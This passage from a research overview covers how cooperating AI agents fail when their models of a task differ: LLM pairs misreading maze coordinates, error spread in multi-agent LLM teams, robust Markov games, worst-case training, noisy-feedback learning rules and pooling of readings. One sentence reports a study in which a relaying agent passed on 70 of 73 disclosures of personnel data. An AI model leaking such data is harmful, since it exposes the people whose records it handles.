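The estimate may be more useful in tasks with many steps. In a version of Overcooked limited to 100 steps, pairs with compatible depths took 44 to 51 steps on average to deliver a soup, while incompatible pairs took 84 to 99. Two adaptive agents took about 51. Compatible depths mattered less in a variant of the first game with three options and more random choices. There, compatible pairs scored 47 to 74 points and incompatible pairs scored 35 to 66, while two agents choosing entirely at random would average 50.

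### Different notations in one conversation

If agents can talk, they can in principle settle such differences before they act. Davidson and colleagues tested 32 models on 6 × 6 mazes. Two agents each received a map with about half the squares hidden, and the two maps together showed the whole maze. The agents had to agree on each move but could describe the maze however they liked. Most models that could solve a maze alone did much worse when paired with a copy of themselves, even when the model working alone also had to combine the two half-maps.

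In one conversation between two copies of Grok-3, one agent gave positions as row and column, and the other read them as column and row. The start was at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5), which are the same squares under both readings, so the agents did not immediately notice the difference. The square that one called (1,2) was (2,1) to the other, so their descriptions of the maze conflicted. Exchanging more observations could not resolve the conflict until they agreed on what the coordinates meant.

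How a conversation opened strongly affected its result. Davidson and colleagues scored each attempt by the fraction of the distance to the goal that the pair covered. A pair of o3 and the weaker gpt-4.1-mini scored 0.77 when o3 spoke first and 0.62 when gpt-4.1-mini did. When o3 spoke first, it defined its coordinates and asked for the missing squares, but when it spoke second, it partly copied its partner's less precise style.

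A single opening message from o3 also substantially improved conversations that two weaker agents then completed. When weaker agents started the conversation and o3 later replaced one of them, o3 helped less the longer they had talked. These models date from 2025, so the scores may not apply to current models. The experiment covers only errors within a single conversation, because the agents started a new conversation for each maze.

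### How errors spread through longer runs

Most evidence on longer runs concerns errors that agents pass to one another, whatever their origin. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) counts errors in teams that discuss a problem over several rounds. New errors were most frequent in the second round, when agents first responded to each other's answers. Later rounds had fewer new errors, but a larger share of the failures in those rounds were failures to recover from earlier errors. This looks more like errors persisting than errors growing, although a count does not show whether each error became more serious.

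*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traces 95 failed runs back to their origins. The error typically passed through five recorded steps before it became visible. Most often, one agent formed a false belief about the task and sent it to another, which acted on it. In Magentic-One, one of the systems studied, 90% of failed runs contained unused evidence against the error. In CaptainAgent, another of the systems, 20% of failures began when the managing agent gave the group the wrong task. This is a direct form of task misspecification, but the agents shared the same wrong task, so they could fail even if they cooperated perfectly.

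A sample of failed runs cannot show how often teams correct their errors. If each step had a 20% chance of stopping an error, five steps would stop about two thirds of errors, and the sample would include none of them. *EAIR* (2026), a study of simulated company workflows, found that later steps sometimes stop a failure. But in one of its tests with personnel data, the agent that relayed answers passed on 70 of 73 disclosures by specialist agents, so the extra step gave little protection.

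Developers may be able to identify teams that are vulnerable to spreading errors before running them. A method in *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) uses the responses of individual agents to predict how far errors will spread through a system. Across ten subject areas, its predicted rankings had an average correlation of 0.81 with the measured ones. Its estimates of the amount of spread were much less consistent, and were off by an average of 0.02 to 0.49 depending on the subject.

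## Other ways to allow for a wrong model

In the experiments described so far, agents did better after training on noisy tasks, or after receiving a full specification or shared written principles. Researchers have developed four other remedies that each make an agent rely less on an exact model, but not all of them lead two agents to the same choice.

| Remedy | What it assumes | Whether the agents' choices then agree |
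|---|---|---|
| Worst-case training | One central model, and limits on how wrong it can be | Only if caution favours the same option for both |
| Domain randomisation | A realistic range of tasks to train on | Not if their versions of the task differ later |
| Learning rules for noisy feedback | Errors that average zero, and a game with a suitable shape | Yes in such games, but the lever game is not one |
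| Pooling of readings | A reliable channel and a common rule for combining readings | Yes, if every message arrives |

### Planning for the worst case

A *robust Markov game* replaces the single model of a task with a set of possible models. Each agent i has an uncertainty set U_i and chooses the policy π_i that maximises

min J_i(π_i, π_others, E) over all models E in U_i.

An agent's worst-case return is its expected return under the worst model in its uncertainty set, given the other agents' policies. At a robust equilibrium, no agent can raise its worst-case return by changing only its own policy. In *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2020) treat the worst model as chosen by an imaginary extra player, "nature". They prove that a robust equilibrium exists if the states and actions are finite and the uncertainty sets are closed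 and bounded.

*Sample-Efficient Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in the Face of Environmental Uncertainty* (Shi, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2024) builds the sets around a nominal model of the dynamics. Agent i allows for any model that moves at most a share σ_i of the nominal model's probability from some next states to others. If the nominal model gives a staircase a 5% chance of collapse and σ_i is 0.1, the robot allows for a chance of up to 15%. The real chance in the earlier example was 30%, so σ_i would have to be at least 0.25 to cover it.

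In the lever game, this kind of caution can leave a mismatch in place. Suppose A and B each allow for an error of up to 4 points in any reading. A's readings of 8, 6 and 3 become worst-case values of 4, 2 and −1, and B's readings of 5, 8 and 6 become 1, 4 and 2. A still pulls lever 1 and B still pulls lever 2, because subtracting the same margin from every lever does not change their order. Shi and colleagues' theory does not face this problem, because all the agents' sets are centred on the same nominal model. The agents may distrust that model to different degrees, but they share its predictions.

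Caution can produce agreement if some options are more uncertain than others. In an earlier example with two levers, both agents read lever 1 with noise level 5 and lever 2 with noise level 0.5. Suppose each agent subtracts twice the noise level, which is 10 points from lever 1 and 1 point from lever 2:

| How the agents compare the two levers | Chance of the same choice | Average score |
|---|---|---|
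| By raw readings | 58% | 2.6 |
| By readings corrected towards the average | 82% | 4.5 |
| By worst-case values | 90% | 4.4 |

The cautious agents match most often because they nearly always pull the lever that both can read well. They score slightly lower than the agents that correct their readings because they pass over lever 1 even when it is clearly better.

Shi and colleagues give an example in which small differences between models matter much more. A fisherman and a law enforcer play a game that depends on a parameter p. In equilibrium, the fisherman loses his licence at p = 0.049 but receives no punishment at p = 0.051. The robust equilibrium is the same at both values, so two agents whose models differed this slightly could still reach compatible policies.

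### What worst-case training costs

Zhang, Sun and colleagues tested worst-case training, in which a "nature" policy, trained alongside the agents, supplies unfavourable rewards. They added random errors to the rewards in several simulated games, including a cooperative one in which three agents had to occupy three landmarks without colliding. In that game, agents trained by either the standard or the worst-case method succeeded almost every time when there were no errors, but only worst-case training still produced high success rates when the errors were large.

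In a competitive game, an agent tried to occupy a target while an adversary tried to keep it away. The table shows how many steps per episode the agent spent on the target against an adversary with standard training:

| Noise in the rewards | Agent with standard training | Agent with worst-case training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.8 | 5.1 |
| 1 | 6.2 | 10.2 |
| 2 | 3.8 | 7.2 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 5.4 |

Without noise, worst-case training lowered the score by more than two thirds. Caution alone does not explain this drop, because the same method scored twice as high with a little noise as with none. In a third game, where predators chased prey, worst-case training did no harm even without noise. According to the review summary that NeurIPS (2020) published with the paper, the work was borderline and needed a more extensive and accurate empirical evaluation.

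The noise in these games made learning harder because the agents learned from unreliable rewards. Unlike in the lever game, it did not give partners conflicting versions of a task. *Distributionally Robust Markov Games with Average Reward* (2025) later found that a robust learner outperformed a standard one against a worst-case adversary. The robust learner had trained for this situation, so the result gives little indication of how it would perform under ordinary errors.

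Worst-case training can also need a lot of data, because the learner has to keep the outcomes of different joint actions separate, and ten agents with five actions each have nearly 10 million joint actions. *Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, 2026) uses a small example to show why the outcomes can't be combined. Two equally likely joint actions lead to states worth 0 and 1, and in the worst case half the probability moves to the worse state. The worst-case values of the two actions are 0 and 1/2, which average 1/4. If the learner mixed the outcomes of both actions before taking the worst case, it would get 0 instead.

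Shi and colleagues' method samples all of them. Wang's method samples only the joint actions that the agents try during learning, and takes a batch of outcomes each time. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the guarantees require these numbers of samples:

| Method | Samples needed |
|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | S H³ D (A₁ × A₂ × … × Aₙ) / ε² |
| Wang | S H⁵ D⁴ A_max / ε⁴ |

S is the number of states, H the number of steps, A_i the number of actions of agent i, A_max the largest of these, and ε the permitted error. D is the smaller of H and 1/σ, where σ is the smallest of the agents' margins. If a task has 10 steps, each agent has five actions, and σ and ε are both 0.1, Wang's bound is lower than the other for teams of twelve or more, but about 2 million times higher for two agents. Both results are for tasks with a limited number of states; *Taming the Curses of Multiagency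 in Robust Markov Games* (2026) extends such guarantees to large state spaces.

Wang's guarantee is for a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, because finding a robust Nash equilibrium can be computationally intractable even for two players. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, a shared device draws a joint action and sends each agent its part, and no agent gains on average by ignoring the device. Such a device would solve the lever game immediately by assigning lever 2 to both agents. Two independently built robots have such a device only if their developers have agreed on one.

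### Training on many tasks without private errors

*Domain randomisation* trains an agent on many variations of a task so that it does not depend on the details of one simulator. Anwar and colleagues mention it as a remedy for wrong dynamics in single-agent research. It can also help a team whose members share an error. If both rescue robots trained on staircases with collapse rates between 1% and 50%, they would learn to be careful on stairs, and neither would have to work out what the other believed.

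But if both agents see the same version of each training task, an agent learns nothing new about the task from its partner's move. Suppose the lever values change in every episode and both agents receive the same noisy readings at noise level 2. They always favour the same lever, so they never mismatch, and they average 6.20 points per round. If the agents later receive separate readings with the same amount of noise, their average in the first round falls to 2.69.

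The agents would also have had no practice in responding to the mismatch. In training, A never learned that B's choice of lever 2 could be evidence about that lever's value, because B always chose based on readings that A also had. More varied lever values would not change this. The two agents have to train with different readings of the same levers, as they do in noisy zero-shot coordination.

Some developers would instead hide the varying details from both agents. Agents without readings could still learn to toss a coin after a mismatch, but they could not learn to find the more valuable levers. Agents that receive private observations during the task might learn to interpret a partner's moves, because those moves could reflect something only the partner had seen.

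### Learning rules for noisy feedback

Agents can also do without a model and adjust their actions directly from feedback. Hsieh, Antonakopoulos and colleagues (2022), in *No-regret learning in games with noisy feedback*, study a rule in which each player makes two adjustments per round:

1. It looks ahead from its current position x_t, using the previous round's feedback, and plays y_t = x_t − γg_{t−1}.
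2. It receives new feedback g_t and updates its position to x_{t+1} = x_t − ηg_t.

The feedback g estimates how the player's loss changes with its own action. The standard version of the rule uses the same step size for both adjustments, so γ = η.

This version fails in a game where one player chooses θ to make the product θφ small and the other chooses φ to make it large. The only equilibrium is at θ = φ = 0. In each round, the players receive feedback for either 3θφ or −θφ, with equal probability, so the feedback is correct only on average. Hsieh and colleagues show that the standard rule then moves the players away from the equilibrium, whether its step size is constant or decreasing.

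A calculation for small, constant steps shows the reason. On average, the squared distance from the equilibrium changes in each round by a fraction of about

η(5η − 2γ),

where 5 is the average of 3² and 1². With equal steps this is 3η², so the distance grows. It shrinks if γ is more than 2.5 times η. With both steps at 0.01, the distance grows about 4.5-fold over 10,000 rounds. If only the look-ahead step is raised to 0.1, the distance falls below a thousandth of its starting value.

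Hsieh and colleagues measure success by *regret*, the difference between a player's total loss and what it would have lost with the best fixed action. If all players use suitable separate step sizes and the errors are proportional to the feedback, expected regret stays below a constant however long they play. If the errors have a fixed size, expected regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. Hsieh and colleagues also give a version that sets its own step sizes and needs no prior information about the game or the noise. Wang's later method also uses a separate no-regret learner for each agent, but reduces the noise by averaging a batch of outcomes.

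The example is a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, so it does not show that the rule helps partners coordinate. The theory also covers some cooperative games. It requires that the players' adjustments, taken together, never lead away from any equilibrium. The earlier effort example meets this condition because the team's output has a single peak. If each agent could measure how output changed with its own effort, its false belief about A would do no harm, since A does not affect that slope.

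The lever game does not meet the condition. Both agents pulling lever 1 is an equilibrium, and so is both pulling lever 2, but mixtures of the two score worse. An adjustment that improves on a mixture must therefore lead away from one of the equilibria. The theory also assumes that errors average zero from round to round, but A reads a lever worth 6 as 8 in all sixteen rounds.

### Pooling the readings before acting

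If A and B can exchange their readings, they can average them and avoid the mismatch:

| | Lever 1 | Lever 2 | Lever 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's reading | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| B's reading | 5 | 8 | 6 |
| Average | 6.5 | 7 | 4.5 |

Both now pull lever 2, the best lever. In general, if the two errors are independent and each has variance s², their average has variance s²/4 + s²/4 = s²/2. At noise level 2, the variance falls from 4 to 2.

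Pooling raises the team's average score in one round from 2.69 to 6.38. Nearly all of this gain comes from agreement. If A named its favourite lever and B followed, they would average 6.20, so the better estimates from pooling add only 0.18 points. A single message is therefore almost as useful as a full exchange, provided the agents know which of them should send it. Over sixteen rounds, a pair that pools at the start averages about 102 points, compared with 92 for a pair that tosses coins after a mismatch. Agents that can toss coins would therefore do better not to pool if the exchange took more than 10 points off their score.

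If A has noise level 1 and B has noise level 5, a plain average of their readings has variance 6.5, much worse than A's own variance of 1. Weighting each reading by the inverse of its variance brings this down to 0.96, but the agents must then know both noise levels. The reduction in noise also depends on how the errors are related. If both agents rely on the same faulty map, pooling does not remove the map's error. They would still agree, because they apply the same rule to the same numbers.

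Agents that pool their readings must also trust the messages and the channel. If a faulty sensor made B report 12, 3 and 6, both agents would pull lever 1, which is worth 6, instead of the lever worth 7. A partner with its own interests might also exaggerate the value of the lever it prefers. Messages can also get lost. If B receives A's readings but A does not receive B's, and neither notices, B follows the average while A follows its own readings. At noise level 2, they then choose the same lever 76% of the time, compared with 53% when neither receives anything.

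In Shimron and Indelman's method for limiting communication, a robot considers what its partner may have seen and calculates how likely each joint action is to be best given everyone's data. It selects the action most likely to be best if that probability exceeds a chosen threshold, and otherwise asks to exchange data.

By the same calculation, the lever readings would make A 80% sure that lever 1 has the highest average and B 76% sure that lever 2 does. Both would ask for an exchange if the threshold were 90%, but at 75% each would select its own favourite. Shimron and Indelman therefore add a second check on whether the partner would select the same joint action. Their method assumes that messages arrive instantly and without errors, and that the robots start from the same beliefs. To use it for errors about the task, the robots would also need a shared noise model.

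### How much error a structured model tolerates

Several of these remedies depend on a prior, which may itself be wrong. *Cooperating with Future Collaborators* (Qiao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested this for teams in which some agents gather information for others to use later. The early agents inspect possible jobs, some of which cannot be done, and leave the results for the later ones. During training, a model of the task estimates which inspections should help, and the early agents learn by imitation to choose those inspections. The model includes the probability, between 20% and 80%, that each type of job can be done.

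Qiao and colleagues changed these probabilities in the training model but left the true task as it was. In the most extreme test, they reversed the probabilities, so a job with an 80% chance of being possible had a 20% chance in the model.

| Probabilities in the training model | Jobs completed in a simple plane | Jobs completed in a warehouse | Warehouse episodes with every job completed |
|---|---|---|---|
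| Correct | 78.2% | 80.0% | 42.2% |
| All set to 50% | 76.4% | 78.4% | 33.9% |
| Reversed | 76.7% | 77.5% | 35.5% |
| Same learner without the method | 64.1% | 58.6% | not compared here |

The wrong probabilities only slightly lowered the number of completed jobs but had a larger effect on how often a team completed every job. Reversing the probabilities may be a milder error than it seems, because a job with an 80% chance and one with a 20% chance are equally uncertain, so the early agents may still make many of the same inspections. The agents also kept learning from rewards in the true task and did not use the faulty model after training.

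Errors elsewhere in the training method did far more damage. In another test, when Qiao and colleagues assigned the predicted values of the later agents' actions to the wrong actions, completion fell to 37% in the plane and 29% in the warehouse, well below the scores without the method. In both tests, the whole team trained together with one faulty model, so the results do not show what happens when partners have learned from different ones.
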